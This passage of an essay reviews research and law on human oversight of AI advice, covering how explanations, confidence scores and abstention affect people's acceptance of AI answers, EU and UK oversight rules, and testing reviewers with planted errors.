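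*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that participants could not solve themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, who saw eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers they accepted, calculated from the published scores.

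| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65 | 52 | 12 |
| An argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 17 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 21 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68 | 47 | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who saw the model's full reasoning told them apart just as well, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Those who saw both sides accepted fewer answers, whether right or wrong, which would make them less accurate with a better model. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those who saw the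 full reasoning would have judged about 73% correctly and those who saw both sides about 66%. With only 25 people in each group, even the difference between 8 and 21 points is uncertain.

Explanations helped most clearly in Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, which used ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI answered six correctly. People who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. People who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT agreed with 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. They scored 72.5% overall, compared with 60% for the AI and 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. Explanations written by human experts helped much less.

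On the visual puzzles, however, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, and no form of help was clearly better than showing the answer alone. Readers can check an explanation of a logic question against the question's wording, but to check a description of a visual pattern, they may have to solve the puzzle again. That would fit Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, although Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group and did not measure how hard the explanations were to check.

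### When the AI should decide, help or stay silent

If people misjudge an AI's advice, a designer can choose which questions to give them. Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking experiment to find out when the AI should decide alone, when a person should decide with its help, and when a person should decide without it. People did better than the AI only when the AI estimated a 33% to 69% chance that a statement was true.

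They then tried five policies on new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, where statements the AI decided alone count as zero.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see a rough estimate with three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
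| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Letting it judge the statements it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points over showing people everything, and more than halved their work. Showing people its estimate on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, and almost none from having both work on the same statement.

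This policy doesn't make people better at telling good AI advice from bad. It prevents them from rejecting good advice by letting the AI make some decisions alone, but then nobody can catch the AI's errors in those decisions. When the AI is only just confident enough to decide alone, it is wrong almost a third of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that participants made too little use of the AI's estimates mainly because they put too much faith in their own findings. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points. Correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1, because they already gave its estimates about the right weight. Showing people like these how often their confident answers are wrong might help more than reassuring them about the AI. But an earlier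 study found that radiologists judged their own abilities well and gave the AI too little weight.

Selective assistance leaves less for people to do when the AI is better. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, replaced GPT-4o and could search the web, the best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%. Its advantage over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4.

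Dividing the work in this way depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. The best rule for choosing between the AI's answer and the people's answer scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

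The researchers also looked for better ways to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was reliable only where the AI's preferred answer was right (17.4 points). People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even though showing two answers should help most when the first is wrong and the second is right. But there is no sign that they did worse on the AI's errors than they would have alone.

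In another condition, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people about those it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, lowered it by almost 42 on graduate-level science, and didn't help people detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, GPT-5-mini produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether that AI was being deceptive. People can't catch an error this way if none of the AI's questions cover it.

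### Stating uncertainty and declining to answer

An assistant can also tell people how sure it is. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable statements of uncertainty improved people's accuracy, trust and satisfaction. But according to *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), language models tend not to express doubt, and the confidence they state is often a worse guide to their accuracy than measures such as how consistently they give the same answer.

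Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score has limited use, because people can't tell from it which of the answers rated 80% likely are wrong. This is why confidence scores didn't make people's decisions more accurate in earlier research that Palod and colleagues cite, even though the scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy. On Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, people who saw the AI's probability for every option scored 47.0%, slightly below those who saw only its answer.

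General warnings do even less to help people tell good AI advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but people generally became no better at relying on the AI when they should, and some grew more confident after relying on it badly.

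AI companies have published rules on how their models should handle reliance. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. It also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it, which is close to asking for discrimination. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. These rules are not evidence that users catch more errors, because they only set out how a model should answer.

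A model won't know which of its answers are wrong, so it has to decide how sure to be before it answers, and OpenAI's ranking doesn't settle that. The right threshold depends partly on how well the user would do without the model. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, advice helped on average if the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. A chatbot designed only to raise its users' average score should therefore have declined to answer when its chance of being right was below 36%. The threshold is higher for people who can solve more of the puzzles themselves, and higher still where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

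An AI that declines to answer some questions can also change how people treat the answers it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them either every time or only some of the time. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes held back, apparently because they found it less tiring to weigh the advice against their own judgment. Others tended to accept less. The AI held back at random and its advice was always sound, so accepting more of it was bound to look like an improvement. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, the self-rated experts might have accepted more of its errors too.

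## What this means for human oversight of AI advice

Many laws allow AI systems to advise on loans, job applications or prison sentences on condition that a person reviews the advice. The argument behind these laws runs roughly as follows:

1. A person reviews the AI's advice before it takes effect and can override it.
2. She can tell when the advice is wrong.
3. So decisions are safer with her than without her.

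The experiments weaken but don't refute the claim that she can tell when the advice is wrong, since people usually caught some errors. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that she doesn't spoil more good advice than she corrects bad. ChatBench's workers corrected 38% of GPT-4o's errors but spoiled about 9% of its far more numerous right answers, so they were less accurate than GPT-4o alone. They still did much better with GPT-4o than without it, which is a good reason to give people AI advice but not a reason to think that their review makes the advice safer.

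According to the human oversight framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a reviewer's success depends on whether errors are detectable, whether she can identify them, and whether she has effective ways to intervene. The framework also accounts for the risks that people add by intervening. A loan officer who sees only a credit score can't do much about a wrong one, however careful she is, because she has no information that shows the error.

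### Three jobs for a reviewer

Correcting errors is only one reason to have a person review an AI's advice. A reviewer may also take responsibility for the decision, or give the person it affects a chance to be heard. Suppose a bank's AI recommends refusing a loan. A loan officer who checks the application against the applicant's payslips may find that the AI misread his income. If she signs the refusal, he knows who has to justify it. If she meets him, he can explain that the missed payments on his record were the bank's mistake.

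A person who oversees an AI's advice may do one part of her job well and another badly. Signing a refusal takes no skill at finding errors, and she can be answerable for a decision she barely examined. Hearing an applicant depends less on spotting the AI's errors, because he can bring facts the AI never had. The hearing won't help him, however, if she always believes the AI's score over what he tells her.

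Experiments that measure accuracy can show how well people correct errors, but not whether a hearing was fair or whether the right person took responsibility. An organization that doesn't separate these three jobs of human oversight can offer a signature as proof that somebody checked the advice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control but weaken their control in practice.

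### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets detailed rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education (European Commission, *Article 14*). Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they can tell, no other EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

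Knowing that an AI can be wrong may not help people much. The students in Skitka's cockpit study knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer misses 40% of false matches and their errors are independent, 16% of false matches will get past both reviewers. But the reviewers are looking at the same pair of faces, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, 28% will get past both.

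Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened a related duty, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI instead of ensuring it.

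Data-protection law focuses on decisions rather than AI systems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by other laws. Because of the word "solely", organizations have a reason to add a human reviewer at the end of the process, even one who approves everything. European data-protection authorities have responded with guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture".

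Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an EU Court of Justice ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. They explain that under the ruling, a loan decision can count as automated if an automated score was decisive, even if a bank employee could have decided otherwise. They conclude that a company could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The ruling makes sense given the experiments, in which people could override the AI but often followed it.

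The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but a draft compromise among EU governments appears to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights group.

The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since February 5, 2026, organizations there have been freer to make wholly automated decisions, provided they put safeguards in place. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, calls the new approach "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal news site Inside Privacy. This approach puts more weight on hearing people's objections after the decision.

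A decision now counts as solely automated in the UK if it has no "meaningful human involvement". For employers, according to a legal guide published by Chambers, meaningful involvement requires someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A recruiter could have that authority and still approve every rejection the AI proposes. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organizations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

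*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court required judges to use their own discretion and not let the score determine the sentence. It also required each score to come with a written list of concerns about COMPAS. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it concluded that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

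### Whether oversight rules protect people

Green thinks the Loomis ruling is circular because a risk score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, but a score could do this in close cases without determining the sentence alone. Green also cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and others to give more weight to risk than they otherwise would. If judges don't notice this effect, telling them to limit the score's influence won't do much to reduce it.

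His wider argument draws on 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that they all depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which put more people in jail. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, so overrides can introduce injustice as well as correct it.

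Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, then answer criticism by pointing out that the staff have the final say, and blame them if something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, investigators would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green accepts that they could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

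Some reviewers do better than Green's argument suggests. Law students who reviewed default judgments with an AI assistant were at least as accurate as the assistant alone, probably because they could check its recommendations against the case file. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Less evidence comes from workplaces than from laboratories. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Reviewers at work may know their cases better than volunteers in an experiment, but they may be more tired and have more cases waiting.

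Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, which it may not be if the decision requires a lot of individual judgment. The agency would then have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, testing laypeople first and then the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

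His view is close to that of researchers who defend oversight but want evidence that it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company complies with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for example whether overseers are adequately trained and know about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and override correctly.

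A checklist is cheap, but an oversight arrangement can pass it and still fail. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI would have met any reasonable training requirement, yet planted errors still lowered their diagnostic scores. Experiments can reveal such failures, but they are expensive, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and they may need repeating whenever the AI or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result, but this would miss reviewers who clearly pass the checklist and still catch very few errors.

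Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can easily enforce the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. Article 14 places this duty on the company that supplies the AI system, but the organization that uses the system controls some of the causes, such as heavy workloads. Another article requires that organization to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together and hold both organizations responsible.

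Proving that a reviewer was biased is harder. One bad decision isn't enough, because unbiased reviewers make mistakes too. Re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much, so a court would probably rely on psychologists who examined the working conditions and records, such as how many seconds each review took.

A court may also have no agreed right answer to judge the decision against. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and others, in which the supplier of a hiring system promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This is unfair by the supplier's standard, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer may reasonably conclude that the process was fair. European discrimination law has tended to rely more on context than on such statistics.

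Laux and Ruschemeier also warn about rules that target only automation bias. A supplier worried about fines could fill its system with expressions of doubt, so that reviewers reject more of its advice, good and bad. A qualified applicant whom the AI recommended might then be turned down. They would like technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to reject good advice.

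Testing reviewers would partly solve the problem of proof. If reviewers at a bank miss 70 of 100 planted errors, a regulator doesn't need to know what they were thinking. But nobody can plant an error where there is no agreed answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require costly tests of every high-risk system.

Green would add that some systems should not be used, however well people oversee them. Someone who thinks predictive policing is unjust won't change her mind because officers catch its statistical errors, and good test results might make it harder for her to get the system withdrawn. A test can't settle whether to use the system, so that decision should come first. But without a test, an agency can keep claiming that its reviewers protect people, and nobody can show otherwise.

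### People who rate AI output

When building their systems, AI companies also pay reviewers to rate a model's answers. They use the ratings to evaluate the model or to train it to give answers like the highly rated ones. The reviewers' main job is to rate accurately. If they approve a false but plausible statement, training may teach the model to produce more like it, and those errors can then reach the model's users.

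In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers tried to improve such ratings with AI. They asked online participants whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict and 87.7% for an AI rater that could search the web.

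The AI rater was less accurate when its verdicts varied more between runs. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

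The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different kinds of help from the AI. The table shows how the main kinds affected accuracy on the 280 sentences, compared with no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No reliable change |
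| The AI's verdict | More accurate | No reliable change |
| The AI's verdict and its confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Arguments for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, more than with any other kind of help. But they also relied heavily on the AI when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Only the search results with quoted evidence, which left raters to reach their own verdict, reliably raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. However, the evidence may have been sound in many cases where the AI drew the wrong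 conclusion from it, so these raters may have had little bad advice to resist.

In a further round, the researchers gave this kind of help to a larger group and used majority verdicts. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, the best result in the study. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By the last round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Accuracy then reached 90.3% when the sentences were divided between people and the AI, and showing raters the evidence no longer made a reliable difference. These practised raters were less accurate when they saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they had no help. A company that chose its raters' tools from the first few weeks of data could end up with tools that made experienced raters less accurate.

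The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is.

Based on the published figures, the AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, which no person reviewed. Those 125 make up about three quarters of the errors that remained at 91.3% accuracy. Better raters or tools for the 280 uncertain sentences can't remove them. To find such errors, a company would also have to send people a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

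### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organization can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing known errors into their ordinary work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends doing this regularly. It also recommends checking whether reviewers can catch errors without the AI's help, and comparing how often they override the AI with how often the AI is wrong.

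A reviewer who never overrides an AI that sometimes makes mistakes is not correcting those mistakes. But a reviewer can override at the right rate and still miss most errors. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and she overrides 5% of its answers at random, she will catch only about one error in 20. If an AI is right 99% of the time, an excellent reviewer will agree with it about 99% of the time. Yet some of the guidance that Green reviews treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. A quota of overrides would force this reviewer to reject good advice.

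A test therefore has to count correct and wrong overrides separately, as Schoeffer and colleagues do, because a reviewer improves on the AI only if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones. Suppose a loan officer corrects 60% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations.

| AI accuracy | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Change in right decisions |
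|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 16 | +104 |
| 90% | 60 | 18 | +42 |
| 95% | 30 | 19 | +11 |
| 99% | 6 | 20 | −14 |

She makes decisions more accurate as long as the AI is right less than about 97% of the time. ChatBench's workers, who corrected 38% of the AI's wrong answers but changed 9% of its right answers to wrong ones, would improve on an AI only if it were right less than about 81% of the time.

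These counts give every mistake equal weight. If letting an error through does ten times as much harm as overturning a correct answer, the loan officer is still worth having when the AI is 99% accurate, because preventing six serious mistakes outweighs causing 20 minor ones. An organization should set the weights for the two kinds of mistake before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose weights that make its reviewers look worthwhile.

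Planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. A loan officer who notices an income listed as $9 million may miss one that is $9,000 too high, so it helps to report the catch rates for obvious and plausible errors separately. Planted errors also have to be fairly rare. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears, so a test in which a third of the recommendations are wrong would make reviewers look more vigilant than they are in their normal work.

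Measuring how often a reviewer catches errors is slow when planted errors are rare. Estimating this catch rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 planted errors. If a reviewer handles 50 cases a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, she will need about 200 working days to see that many. A team of ten could do it in 20 days, but this would measure the team's overall catch rate, which could be high even if one reviewer caught almost nothing.

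To measure how much correct advice reviewers overrule, the organization also needs recommendations it knows are right, for example because specialists have checked them independently. Other reviewers should judge the same cases without the AI. If they miss the same errors, the cases may just be hard, as they were for many of the lung pathologists. If they catch far more errors, seeing the AI's advice is probably causing the misses, and the organization may do better to have people judge each case before seeing the advice.

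A test that plants errors in the AI's advice should follow each case after the reviewer rejects the advice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends checking whether reviewers could change outcomes. If a manager routinely restores the AI's recommendation, the errors a reviewer catches can still harm applicants. Somebody must also remove the planted errors before they can affect a real applicant.

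Faster or more confident reviews are no substitute for these measurements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The usual display listed every step, and people using it missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using this display found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

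## What more capable AI systems change

Reviewers would matter less if AI systems made hardly any errors, and many people expect rising capability to solve the problems of relying on AI. Shaw and Nave's claim seems to support them:

1. When people rely on an AI, their accuracy rises with its accuracy.
2. AI systems are quickly becoming more accurate.
3. So people who rely on AI will reason better and better.

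A study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how much there might be to gain. Their system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who decide what to ask a patient and which tests to order. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

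A doctor using such a system could improve a lot. ChatBench's workers were right on about 91% of the questions that GPT-4o got right. A physician who did as well with MAI-DxO would correctly diagnose about 76% of the difficult cases (91% of the 83% that MAI-DxO gets right), even if she never caught one of its errors. Dominic King of Microsoft says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO asks for the information it needs, which might help people like those in Bean and colleagues' study who left out important symptoms.

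But Microsoft compared the AI with physicians working individually, and did not test physicians who had the AI's help. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 did barely better than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. Microsoft's cases were also simulated, so the study can't show any effect on patients' health. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston, but it will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, so it won't measure how physicians perform with the AI's help either.

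The argument also concludes more than its premises support. A physician who copied every diagnosis would score 83% on the difficult cases, then fall back to 36% when the system was offline, because her own reasoning would not have improved. For a patient with a rare disease, a correct diagnosis may be all that matters, so the more modest conclusion, that people who rely on better AI will be right more often, is still important if true.

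### Reviewing an AI that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a skilled reviewer checks 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 99% of the time. She corrects eight of its ten errors and changes only 2% of its 990 right answers, about 20, to wrong ones. Only 29% of her overrides are right, and accuracy falls from 99% to about 97.8%.

If *q* is the AI's accuracy and *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, she improves on it only if she spoils a smaller share of its right answers than:

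- *c*(1 − *q*) / *q*

The table shows this limit for a reviewer who corrects 80% of errors.

| AI accuracy | Right answers she can afford to spoil |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 11 |
| 99% | 1 in 124 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,249 |

A tired person can spoil one answer in 124 just by misreading a line or clicking the wrong button.

This is a good reason not to let one person override such an AI on her own judgment, but checking it can still be worthwhile. Her overrides do more good than harm if leaving an error uncorrected is more than about two and a half times as harmful as changing a right answer to a wrong one. A second person could also review her overrides before they take effect. Suppose he upholds 80% of her correct overrides and 10% of her wrong ones. About six corrections and two mistakes would then take effect, raising accuracy to 99.4%. He would need to review only 28 cases, though he would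 help less if the same things misled him.

Having her review fewer answers may work even better. Suppose the AI assesses loan applications, and all ten of its errors are among 50 applications from self-employed people. If she reviews only those 50 and is as careful as before, she corrects eight errors and changes about one right answer to a wrong one, which brings overall accuracy to 99.7%. But this works only if somebody knows where the errors are, and high average accuracy can hide them. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, describes an experiment in which management consultants faced a problem with misleading data. They got it right 84% of the time without AI and only 60% to 70% of the time with it. They could not have predicted this from an AI's good record on other business problems.

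### Attention when errors are rare

These examples assume that the reviewer is equally careful however accurate the AI is. The best-known evidence that people change how carefully they work with the AI's accuracy is Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters. Each recruiter judged four job applicants alone, then eight with an AI and feedback, then 32 with the AI but no feedback. Dell'Acqua checked their answers against the applicants' mathematics scores from an international survey. Besides the AIs that were right 75% and 85% of the time, he gave some recruiters one that was always right, but told them it was right more than 99% of the time.

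The table shows results for the last 32 applicants. Each accuracy figure is the unaided score plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of that AI's effect. Collins used the same method for the two imperfect AIs.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
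| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI, though the difference could be chance, and they spent about as long on each application. Only the weaker AI changed that time, adding ten seconds, perhaps because it gave recruiters a second opinion that they thought worth checking. Popular accounts exaggerate these results. Mollick, for example, writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment" and made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI.

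HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". But a difference in accuracy as large as the one Dell'Acqua found between the two imperfect AIs would turn up about half the time even if both had the same effect. The weaker AI's users had a clearer lead on a ten-point score that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Since both groups were right about equally often, most of that lead probably came from differences in confidence. HBS AI Institute also says the weaker AI's users learned its weaknesses and improved, but their advantage over unaided recruiters was about three points in both halves of the task, so they improved no more than people with no AI.

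Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment and would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The 85% AI would have scored about 11 points higher by itself than the recruiters did with its help, because their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. Even with an AI that never erred, recruiters rejected 15% of its recommendations. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than others did (11 points against 17), because they were more inclined to follow their own judgment. Making these recruiters more attentive might only have encouraged them to override the AI more.

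Collins has the better argument about average accuracy. His advice suits a task in which somebody has measured the AI's accuracy, all mistakes are about equally bad, and the recruiter knows nothing that the AI doesn't. Dell'Acqua is more concerned with jobs in which workers have information that the AI lacks and must stay attentive to use it. He suggests designing AI systems to keep these workers engaged, which needn't mean making the systems less accurate.

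His theory is also partly optimistic about better AI. In the more realistic version, where careful work sometimes fails, he expects accuracy to follow a J-shaped curve, dipping as the AI improves and then climbing above its starting point. Recruiters with the perfect AI did far better than all the others, which fits the upper part of that curve, but the experiment gives little evidence of a dip.

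The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of attention in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working properly. But even highly motivated people can't spend more than about half an hour watching for something that hardly ever happens. The operator also loses practice at the job but must take it over when the system fails, which will probably be when the job is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training operators.

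The same applies to someone reviewing an AI's answers. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time and she reviews 50 cases a day, she will see an error about once every 20 working days. That gives her few chances to learn what its errors look like, and people tend to miss rare targets anyway.

Yet a complacent reviewer can be more accurate on average than an alert one. Suppose the reviewer of the 99% AI stops paying much attention. She now corrects only three of its ten errors, but because she rarely disagrees with it, she also changes only 0.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 97.8% to 99.1%. That is an improvement if the AI recommends films, but if it recommends drug doses, five more of its errors now reach patients, and one of those could do more harm than all 18 needless changes she no longer makes.

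### Human–computer chess teams

Chess players have worked with computers through decades of improvement, so chess offers a longer record of what people contribute as programs get better. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, in which teams of people and programs, called centaurs, outperformed the best humans and the best programs. The programs were already superhuman, but centaur players said they could tell where they were better than their program and where it was better.

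The review *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) reports that as chess programs, or engines, got stronger, their users' own playing ability predicted results less well, while skill at choosing and tuning engines became more important. It warns that a human contribution that helps at one stage can become redundant or harmful at another.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move and may use engines, is an extreme example of this. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the player Jon Edwards calls the game a "canary in the coal mine" for other activities. Before engines were strong, a champion could win by a wide margin. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and as late as 1996 Edwards won a North American event with nine more wins than losses.

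Edwards became world correspondence chess champion in 2022 on a tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws. In that final, 119 of the 136 games were drawn, according to a Chess.com post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and only four of the 120 games between the other players had a winner. During the next final, a user of the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) said he would not be surprised if the event had only one win, caused by somebody miscopying the engine's move.

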